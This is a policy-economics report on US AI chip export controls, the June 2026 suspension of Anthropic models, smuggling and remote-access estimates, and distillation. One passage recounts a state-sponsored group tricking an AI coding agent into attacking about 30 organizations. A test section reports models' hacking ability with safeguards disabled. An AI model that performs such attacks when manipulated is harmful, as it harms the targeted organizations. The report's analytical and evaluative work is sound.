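Most countries cannot build an equally good model at home. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the most advanced models grows two to three and a half times each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for them. They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, share computing with their neighbors and keep downloadable models in reserve.

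### How the shutdown differed from a steel tariff

A tariff makes an input more expensive, but the June order cut off access to it. Suppose steel costs $1,000 a ton, and three firms each buy a ton that is worth $1,100, $1,400 and $2,000 to them. Their combined gain is $1,500. If a 25% tariff raises the price to $1,250, the first firm stops buying and loses its $100 gain, and the other two pay $250 more each. The firms lose $600 altogether, but the government collects $500, so the country loses only $100. If the firms can't buy steel at all, they lose the whole $1,500 and the government collects nothing.

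A good substitute can reverse that ranking for the firms. If another material lets them keep 80% of their gain, they lose $300, half of what the tariff costs them. The country still loses more than under the tariff, because the government collects no revenue. Most users of Fable 5 were closer to this case, since they could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. The shutdown also lasted 18 days, while the metal tariffs have lasted for years.

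American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If AI companies start verifying nationality, a future order could leave most Americans unaffected and burden only foreign users and American companies that employ them. But every customer would have to prove who they are, and companies would have to control which employees and automated tools can reach the model.

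The government can also delay access without issuing an order. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked for the limit. The delay did not interrupt users' work, since they did not yet have the models, but they lost the benefit of using them sooner.

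### The case for and against the power

The best argument for such a power is that access to a running model is easy to stop and restore, whereas the damage from a serious attack may be permanent. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If its safeguards failed, waiting months for a formal rule would give attackers time to use it. A pause is worth its cost if:

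chance of a serious attack × damage × share of the damage the pause prevents > cost of the pause

Suppose a pause costs $300 million, an attack would do $20 billion of damage, and the pause would prevent half of it. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 3%. If the pause would prevent only 5% of the damage, because attackers could do nearly as much with other models, the chance would have to be above 30%. The most important disagreement about the June order is therefore whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's tests suggest that the particular weakness Amazon found gave them nothing new. Officials had just learned of the weakness on June 12 and could not yet be sure of that, but their uncertainty justifies a pause of a few days better than it justifies one of 18 days.

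Supporters can also point out that the government got Anthropic to add the new filter, promise officials earlier access to its most capable models, and agree to share information about misuse. Anthropic might have agreed to much of this without an order, since it had already worked with the government on testing before the release.

Some observers thought Anthropic had invited the order by emphasizing how dangerous Mythos was. Cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, found it absurd to keep Britain from using American models while arguing for sales of advanced chips to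 China.

Few of these critics oppose any government power to stop a model. Anthropic wrote on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Froman also wants legislation, because without it officials have to stretch export controls and other laws that Congress wrote for different purposes. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step, in which BIS would publish a control based on the specific technical features that worry it. Companies could then judge before a launch whether they need a license, and customers would be less likely to lose a model three days after they start using it.

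## How much is evaded, and what evasion does to costs and benefits

Chinese companies have found several ways around the controls. Smugglers bring them restricted chips through third countries, which is a crime. Many rent chips in data centers abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. American developers also accuse some Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American models, which usually breaks a contract rather than an export rule.

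Nobody knows how much computing power China gets by evading the controls, but evasion affects their costs as well as their benefits. Nvidia earns the same amount from a chip whether the buyer installs it in Ohio or a middleman sends it on to China.

### Two estimates of chip smuggling

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made the best-known early estimate in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

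Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an article for SemiAnalysis, give a much larger figure. They say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Gigawatts measure the electricity that chips draw, so comparing the two estimates takes a conversion:

number of chips = total power ÷ power per chip

An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, and newer chips need about 2. At those rates, SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s or 750,000 newer chips. CNAS's median of 140,000 chips would draw only about 0.2 gigawatts. But CNAS's estimate covers a single year, while SemiAnalysis's appears to be a running total. Both could be right if smuggling grew severalfold after 2024.

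SemiAnalysis has long noticed that factories ship more chips than it can find in data centers:

missing chips = chips shipped − chips installed outside China − chips in transit or storage

A small error in a large total can produce a big gap. If Nvidia had shipped 30 gigawatts of chips and SemiAnalysis had overlooked 5% of them in data centers outside China, the gap would be 1.5 gigawatts even without any smuggling. SemiAnalysis also uses private sources that outsiders cannot check.

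### What the trade records show

The public evidence of evasion comes from customs records. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap could exist without any evasion, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it ships the product.

Suppose Taiwan ships $100 million of servers directly to China and $7.4 billion to Malaysia, where traders send them on to China. Taiwan records $100 million of exports to China, while China records $7.5 billion of imports from Taiwan. China's figure is 75 times Taiwan's, although nobody has filed a false form. If all the servers are ordinary ones, nobody has broken the chip controls either. Nanos and colleagues explain the difference in recording rules and acknowledge that the customs code includes ordinary servers.

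Their case that many of the servers contain AI chips depends on price. The value of the goods that came through Malaysia and Indonesia, divided by the number of units, gives an average of $350,000 to $450,000, and the average jumped in 2026. If s is the share of AI servers, then:

average price = s × (price of an AI server) + (1 − s) × (price of an ordinary server)

If an AI server with eight chips costs $450,000 and an ordinary one costs $15,000, an average price of $400,000 per unit means that 89% of the units are AI servers. Customs forms might instead count a whole rack of AI servers as one unit. One $3.5 million rack and eight ordinary servers also average about $400,000 per unit, and the rack accounts for 97% of their total value. Either way, most of the money went to AI hardware.

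Nanos and colleagues estimate from these records that the trade is worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of it may have been legal. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026, about a fifth of the $11 billion if the trade figures include them. Nanos and colleagues also go too far in inferring that more AI chips reach China through Malaysia than go to the United States. A higher average price suggests that AI servers are a larger share of the shipments, but not that more AI servers are shipped.

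The $11 billion also accounts for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, it would buy about 220,000 chips, which draw 0.44 gigawatts. The rest of the chips must have arrived in earlier years or by other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but they share the details only with paying subscribers.

A better way to use mismatched trade records is to test whether the gaps grow with the incentive to evade. In a 2004 study of tariff evasion, Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax. Harmless differences in record-keeping should affect lightly and heavily taxed goods alike, so the extra gap was good evidence of evasion.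 A similar study of chips could test whether the gap widened for restricted servers, but not for ordinary ones, each time the rules tightened.

### What prosecutors have proved

Court cases provide firmer evidence of much smaller amounts. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The Justice Department announced the pleas on December 8, 2025, the day President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

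Other cases were still allegations when prosecutors announced them. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people over chips sent through Malaysia and Thailand, including about 400 of Nvidia's older A100s. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder. They alleged that a Southeast Asian company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in a scheme to supply China, and that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of 2025.

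Hsu's $160 million is about 1.5% of the $11 billion that SemiAnalysis sees in the 2026 trade data. The larger figure could still be right, because prosecutors can charge only the people they catch and can reach. The guilty pleas prove that organized smuggling happened and set a minimum for its size.

### Nvidia's compliance record

Nvidia used to play down the smuggling of its AI chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion. The company has also argued that a data center built from smuggled chips is a bad investment because Nvidia will not service or support it.

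Huang changed his position at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, where he conceded that smugglers had probably diverted computers containing Nvidia's chips, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026). His admission makes smuggling harder to dispute but does not show its scale.

The hearing followed a crisis at Nvidia over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. *Nvidia creates 3-member export control panel as Jensen Huang exits* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that Huang resigned in November after scrutiny of his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed, which is suspected of diverting chips to China. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the board first ruled out his return, then reinstated him on November 23.

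Senators of both parties wanted to know what Nvidia knew about its customers. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, saying he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its documents on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors. Neither the accusations nor the suspicion of Megaspeed establishes that Nvidia knowingly broke the law.

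While Huang was out of office, the board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia said the committee would have three directors, with Suzanne Nora Johnson as chair, meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The company's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so compliance staff can raise a doubtful sale with someone other than the executives who want to make it. But the new reporting line does not show Nvidia where a server goes after a customer resells it.

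Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on someone being able to verify how buyers use chips after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing so.

### Remote access before November 2026

Renting was easier than smuggling because it was legal. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But Chinese companies' sites abroad already needed a license to receive advanced chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese AI company could not buy 10,000 chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia without a license, but it could rent the same 10,000 from a Malaysian company.

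Large data centers are hard to hide, so the scale of renting is a little easier to estimate than the scale of smuggling. The best available figure is Garcia Herrero's estimate that about a third of working data-center capacity in four Southeast Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants. This estimate does not measure how many restricted chips Chinese companies use.

Nvidia had begun to limit these rentals before the government did. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that the company was requiring partners to meet a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers. That would still let Chinese customers take almost half of a large data center.

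### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and requires a license for large-scale renting. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and BIS issued it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

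Exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center abroad that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to anyone who re-exports the chips or transfers them within a foreign country. BIS will decide applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses for chips:

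chips allowed without this license = 12,000,000 ÷ TPP per chip

An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit allows roughly 760 H100s. If each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, they would take more than 10 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold that the abandoned Diffusion Rule used for the most advanced models. The limit is therefore high enough for research and modest commercial use but too low for training the largest models at one site.

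A customer might try to rent a little less computing power than the limit from each of several companies. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up computing power across data centers if they are networked to share work. Enforcing this is harder when the data centers have different owners, because no owner sees all of a customer's contracts. Ansari identifies the same weakness in proposals to make cloud companies check their customers' identities.

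The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a license, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". That threat is most serious for operators that plan to buy more American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier deals could be challenged. Nvidia has nevertheless warned its customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

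The rule has a separate license requirement for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States applies only if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

Several kinds of access remain legal:

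- Chinese companies can rent computing power below the threshold.
- Chinese companies can use larger amounts for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online.
- Chinese companies can build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues.
- Buyers in China can receive chips such as the H200 under license. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits sales of each such product to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires the buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users.

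The exemption for recommender systems will be hard to police. A social media company can use the same chips to rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but recommender systems need training too. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works against customers who disguise what they are doing.

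Closing one route also increases demand for the others. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese AI companies may train models at home and run them in data centers abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). They would then need more chips inside China, whether smuggled, licensed or Chinese-made. Black-market prices were already high before the rule took effect. Downing reports a price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips.

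### Copying a model from its answers

Training one model on the answers of another is called distillation. The student model learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, and training reduces its errors:

loss = −Σ over tokens of ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's token)

If training raises the probability the student model gives a token from 10% to 50%, the token's contribution to the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.7. Developers legitimately use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models that cost less to run. It can also transfer some of the abilities of a competitor's model without access to its weights, so controls on exporting weights do not prevent it.

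Anthropic published the most detailed accusations of distillation in February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distillation.

Anthropic can count the exchanges from its own records, but it relies more on inference to identify who was behind an account and what they did with the answers. Anthropic also supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the abilities copied. If DeepSeek's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. But a small set of well-chosen answers can teach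 a model a lot late in training, so the exchanges could have an effect far out of proportion to their number.

Copying a leading model through distillation is cheap compared with training one from scratch. Sixteen million exchanges would cost about $800,000, at 2,000 tokens each and $25 per million tokens. Anthropic earns that money, but it may lose far more if a cheaper model with similar abilities takes its business. Nvidia, by contrast, does not create a competitor when it sells chips that are later smuggled. Blocking distillation also burdens honest users, who may have to prove their identity or accept limits on how they use the model.

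### Who gains and who pays when chips leak

The cost of a control to the seller and the amount of computing power it keeps from China both shrink as evasion grows. In the simplest case, with e as the share of banned sales that smugglers replace:

seller's lost profit = (1 − e) × banned sales × profit per chip

chips kept from China = (1 − e) × banned sales

Suppose that without the control, China would have bought 100,000 chips, each earning the seller a $20,000 profit, and that compliance costs the industry $300 million no matter how many chips still reach China.

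| Share evaded | Chips kept from China | Lost profit | Compliance cost | Total cost per chip kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | $2.0 billion | $0.3 billion | $23,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | $1.0 billion | $0.3 billion | $26,000 |
| 90% | 10,000 | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $50,000 |

A widely evaded export control costs the seller few sales, but companies that comply still pay for lawyers, checks and delays, so each chip kept out of China costs more. Estimates of a control's costs and benefits must therefore assume the same amount of evasion. Critics cannot fairly combine the lost sales of a complete ban with the benefits of a widely evaded one, and supporters cannot do the reverse.

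Smuggling also works like a tariff on Chinese buyers, except that middlemen keep the revenue. In the earlier example, Chinese customers wanted 20,000 chips at $30,000 each. If smugglers charged $40,000, those customers would want only 10,000, and the other 10,000 chips would stay out of China. The chip designer would still earn $30,000 on each chip sold, and the smugglers would collect $100 million to cover their costs, risks and profit. A widely evaded control can still reduce the computing power China gets.

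Smugglers charge more under stricter enforcement because they lose more shipments. If a smuggler pays $400,000 for a server and can sell it in China for $600,000, he breaks even when authorities seize one server in three. If they seize half, he needs to charge $800,000 to break even. Rising black-market prices are therefore a sign of better enforcement, but strong demand for AI would also push them up.

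During a shortage, stricter enforcement costs chip designers very little, because a lawful customer will buy any chip that a smuggler does not. The $11 billion of trade that SemiAnalysis identified is also only about 3% of the $362 billion that Nvidia took in over the year to October 2026.

Enforcement could still hurt Nvidia later, because Chinese developers who use smuggled or rented Nvidia chips keep writing software for them. If they lose those chips, they have to adapt to Chinese ones and may not return, as with the foreign customers of American steel users after 2002. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecom analyst, makes this argument in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. He expects Nvidia to face tougher competition in China even if the United States later eases its restrictions.

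Lawful buyers bear much of the immediate burden. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule. Not all of this is a loss, because the rule aimed to stop some of that business and some may go ahead later. But even a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers now needs a license, and Southeast Asian data centers are already having trouble with lenders.

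Even accurate screening flags many lawful orders when few orders are for smugglers. Suppose 200 of 10,000 orders are for smugglers and a check is right 95% of the time. It catches 190 of the smugglers' orders but also flags 490 lawful ones, so 72% of the flagged orders are lawful. The buyers who placed those lawful orders then have to wait while someone investigates.

Tracking the chips could reduce that burden. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A location check could find a diverted chip without holding up every order, but it could not identify a remote user. Meters inside chips that measure how much computing they do might help identify remote users. Ansari cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months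 to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread.

### Rerouting goods to avoid tariffs

Traders also send goods through third countries to avoid tariffs, but this reduces what the tariffs cost firms that use steel, whereas chip smuggling reduces what export controls cost the firm that sells chips. If foreign steel costs $1,000 a ton and the tariff is 25%, an American parts maker pays $1,250. A trader who spends $100 a ton to disguise the steel's origin can sell it for $1,100. The parts maker saves $150, the government loses $250, and American mills lose some of their protection.

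In both cases, legitimate trade can look like evasion. When China's exports to Vietnam and Vietnam's exports to the United States rose together after the 2018 tariffs, some Chinese goods were just passing through Vietnam, but companies were also moving production there. *Exports in Disguise?* (Iyoha et al., 2024) finds much less rerouting when it traces individual firms than when it uses national figures for each product. SemiAnalysis uses public trade data of the coarser, national kind, which is another reason to treat its estimate with caution.

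Tariff evasion is easier to police than chip smuggling because the goods must pass through American customs, where officials can inspect them and demand unpaid duty. A smuggled chip may travel from Taiwan to Malaysia to China without entering the United States. American officials depend on sellers and foreign governments to notice the smuggling, and even if they later punish the smuggler, they cannot undo the computing the chip has already done.

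## What security and safety the controls buy, set against their cost

Supporters of chip controls say that, in return for the lost sales, the controls weaken China's military and hacking capability, lengthen the American lead in AI, and give more time to make AI safe. The controls could achieve one of these without the others, so each needs its own evidence. The evidence is strongest for the longer lead. Chinese companies make far fewer and weaker AI chips than American companies sell, and most estimates put their best models several months behind. But nobody has measured how much of that lag the controls cause.

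### What supporters claim

The US government's main stated reason for the controls is military. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) reports that BIS publishes a reason for each addition to the Entity List, and that most of these reasons concern Chinese military modernization. Showing that the controls hindered that modernization would require evidence that Chinese forces got worse weapons or got them later, and little such evidence is public. Many military uses of AI, such as guiding a drone, also need much less computing power than the controls restrict.

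Hacking is easier to study because researchers can test how well a model attacks software. But Chinese hackers do not have to use Chinese models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Limits on chip exports cannot prevent such an attack, though better safeguards on American models might.

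The claim that the controls protect the US lead in AI is broader. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says the controls are really aimed at advanced AI, rather than at chips themselves. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that developers with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more powerful systems. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, think democracies have only a "narrow window to pull ahead." The controls work if the US lead over China is wider than it would have been without them. A lead alone does not prove this, because the United States was already ahead in 2022.

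The safety claim depends on what American developers do with their lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable lead would let American labs use part of it to make AI safe. If China is six months behind and American labs use two of those months for extra testing, the gain is two months of testing, and there is no gain if they use none. American labs also compete with each other, in what Woodward and Rogoyski call an enduring race, and slowing China does not relieve that pressure. Good evidence for the safety claim would be a lab that was able to delay a model, and did, because its Chinese rivals were far behind.

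### How listed Chinese firms fared

Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, found 1,227 Chinese organizations on the Entity List and matched 660 to a commercial database of company accounts. Only 149 had enough data to study. The comparison firms come from a pool of about 115,000 unlisted Chinese companies in the same industries, between 2012 and 2024.

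BIS listed these firms in different years, so the study estimates a separate effect for each year's group:

effect(g, t) = (average change for firms listed in year g) − (weighted average change for firms not yet listed by year t)

Both changes run from the year before the listing to year t. The weights favor unlisted firms that resembled the listed ones beforehand. Averaging across the groups gives these results:

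| Outcome | Average change after listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit | No significant change |
| Solvency | No significant change |

Revenue losses grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020.

These percentages may be too high. The study measures outcomes in logarithms, where a coefficient of −0.58 means a fall of 44%. If Albertson and colleagues read their coefficients directly as percentages, the true losses are smaller, though still large. A listed firm could also move its business to a new company that BIS has not listed, which would appear in the data as lost revenue. But the study includes only firms that reported accounts for at least three years after their listing. This leaves out firms that closed sooner, so the study cannot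 show that firms usually survive.

The results do not transfer easily to AI. Before it was listed, the average firm in the study had revenue of about ¥700 million (roughly $100 million) and 637 employees, making it far smaller than Huawei. Albertson and colleagues also note that they did not study controls on particular goods, the kind the United States uses to restrict AI chips.

### Why firms that lost imports did more research

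An earlier control had a different effect. In June 2007 BIS began requiring licenses for certain exports with possible military uses in China. Its draft rule covered 77 product categories, but after public comments and a review it dropped 18 and kept 59. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only the 18 dropped ones. In simplified form:

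y_ft = β × Controlled_f × After2007_t + firm effect + (county × year) effect + controls + ε_ft

Here y_ft is an outcome for firm f in year t, such as its research spending, and β is the effect of the controls.

Affected firms' imports of the controlled products fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% worldwide, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patent applications related to the controlled products more than quadrupled at the firms' Chinese suppliers, but only from about 0.02 to 0.09 per firm a year.

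The increase in patents is more certain than the increase in research spending. BIS dropped products mainly because they had less military relevance, so importers of the other 59 may have worked in fields where research was about to grow anyway. Liu and colleagues find no sign that the groups were diverging before 2007. When they match each affected firm to a very similar one, patents still rise significantly, but research spending does not. The supplier result is weaker because it relies on 2014 supplier records, and some of those companies may have become suppliers because they had already developed good substitutes.

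The two studies are compatible because one covers companies that lost access to nearly all American goods, while the other covers companies that lost particular imports. Liu and colleagues find that affected firms did more research even as their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%.

Suppose a firm has sales of ¥100 million and spends ¥5 million on research. If sales fall by 3.4% and research spending rises by 49%, research goes from 5% of sales to 7.7%, which many firms could afford. If sales fall by 58%, the same increase takes research to almost 18% of sales, which a firm could sustain only with savings, loans or state support. Albertson and colleagues see a partial recovery in listed firms' intangible assets, which include patents, four to five years after listing, and suggest that more patenting explains it.

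Neither study measures whether the research produced anything as good as the American product. A company might spend 49% more to reinvent a part it used to import and still end up with a worse one.

### Chips and computing power

For AI chips, the Chinese substitutes are much worse. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the two companies' output for the research institute Epoch AI:

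total computing power = number of chips × performance per chip

| Company | Chips made in 2026 | Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | Total, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 6 million | About 3.5 | About 21 million |
| Huawei | About 1.5 million | About 0.5 | About 0.75 million |

Somala and Bye put the overall ratio at roughly 25. They expect Huawei to remain about four years behind in both chip performance and total output through 2030. Feith cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimates a larger gap, with Huawei producing 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

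Restrictions on equipment explain much of this gap. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the lithography machines it needs to pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which investigates competition with China, also finds that Chinese AI depends on imported equipment and memory.

Chinese developers have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests. SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought in chips equivalent to at least a million H100s, more than Huawei will make in 2026. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate that chips rented abroad could provide a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

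Chinese companies also have less money to spend. In written testimony to the House committee, Kyle Chan blames their shortage of computing power on both export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Even with no controls, China would probably have bought far fewer chips than the United States. But some Chinese budgets may be small because there are too few good chips to buy, so the controls could have caused part of the spending gap.

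### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 trailed the leading American models by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

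Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on July 16, beat the best American models in tests of building web pages and similar tasks, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Some observers concluded that China had caught up, including Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reports. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*. He put the model at least four months behind and probably six, and thought it did better on benchmarks than in practical use.

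*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most careful public test, reports what the British and American government institutes found about the model's hacking ability a week after its release.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |
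| Browser flaws that the model turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability, so ordinary users would get less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the browser flaws were all in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The results therefore support a clear American lead in hacking, but they don't directly show how many months that lead is. CAISI's tracking since early 2025 shows that both countries' models have improved at hacking but Chinese models still trail, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

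When downloadable models lag behind American ones, defenders have more time to fix software flaws, and American labs don't have to slow down. The delay matters because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or add safeguards to the copies. If an American model finds a flaw in January and a downloadable model can't exploit it until June, defenders with access to the American model have five months to fix it. Each extra month of lag gives them another month. The June 2026 order worked against this benefit by taking Anthropic's best models away from defenders.

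### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips

A rough formula shows how much delay a shortage of computing power might cause:

lag = log₂(ratio of computing power) × time in which frontier models' computing needs double

Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that computing needs double every 6 to 10 months. At that rate, a developer with one twenty-fifth of the computing power would be 4.6 doublings behind, or about two to four years. The measured lag of Chinese developers is well under one year. They have narrowed it by renting and smuggling chips, concentrating them on a few models, using them efficiently and copying from American models.

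The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accuses Moonshot of using several of these methods. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes him as saying that the company acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips, used others in Thailand and distilled Anthropic's Fable model. He said only that the GB300s were "likely" for training. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, so distilling it could have improved Kimi K3 only at the end of training.

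Chinese developers can train large models on Chinese chips, but it is harder, and few leading models appear to rely on them. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained its own large model, Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. The *Financial Times* reported the same year that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to unstable and poorly documented software, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

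### What the November rule might add

The restrictions on renting chips abroad are the best current test of whether less computing power slows Chinese developers. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the rule would probably affect training schedules for Tencent's next models.

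Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year would increase its lag by an amount that depends on how much progress each release brings. If each new model comes as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's newest model will be six months old on average instead of three, which adds three months to the lag. If each release brings only as much progress as before, Moonshot will fall another six months behind every year.

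The formula gives a similar delay for China as a whole. If China lost a third of its computing power, its original supply would be 1.5 times what remained. That is 0.58 of a doubling, or a delay of about 3.5 to 6 months. The one-third loss is a forecast for late 2027, and the calculation assumes that China replaces none of the lost chips. The rule also lets Chinese companies keep renting smaller amounts of computing power, so the actual delay should be shorter.

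The delays of November 2026 had another cause. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to a person cited by The Business Times. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the government's chip rules and how much to the American companies' safeguards.

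### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics argue that export controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won from Nvidia. Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90% of the domestic market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Huawei and Cambricon should gain the most, which Deng (2026) also reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Those sales pay for research, and customers who have to use the chips help find faults in the chips' software. The study by Liu and colleagues supports this argument, since Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded with more patents.

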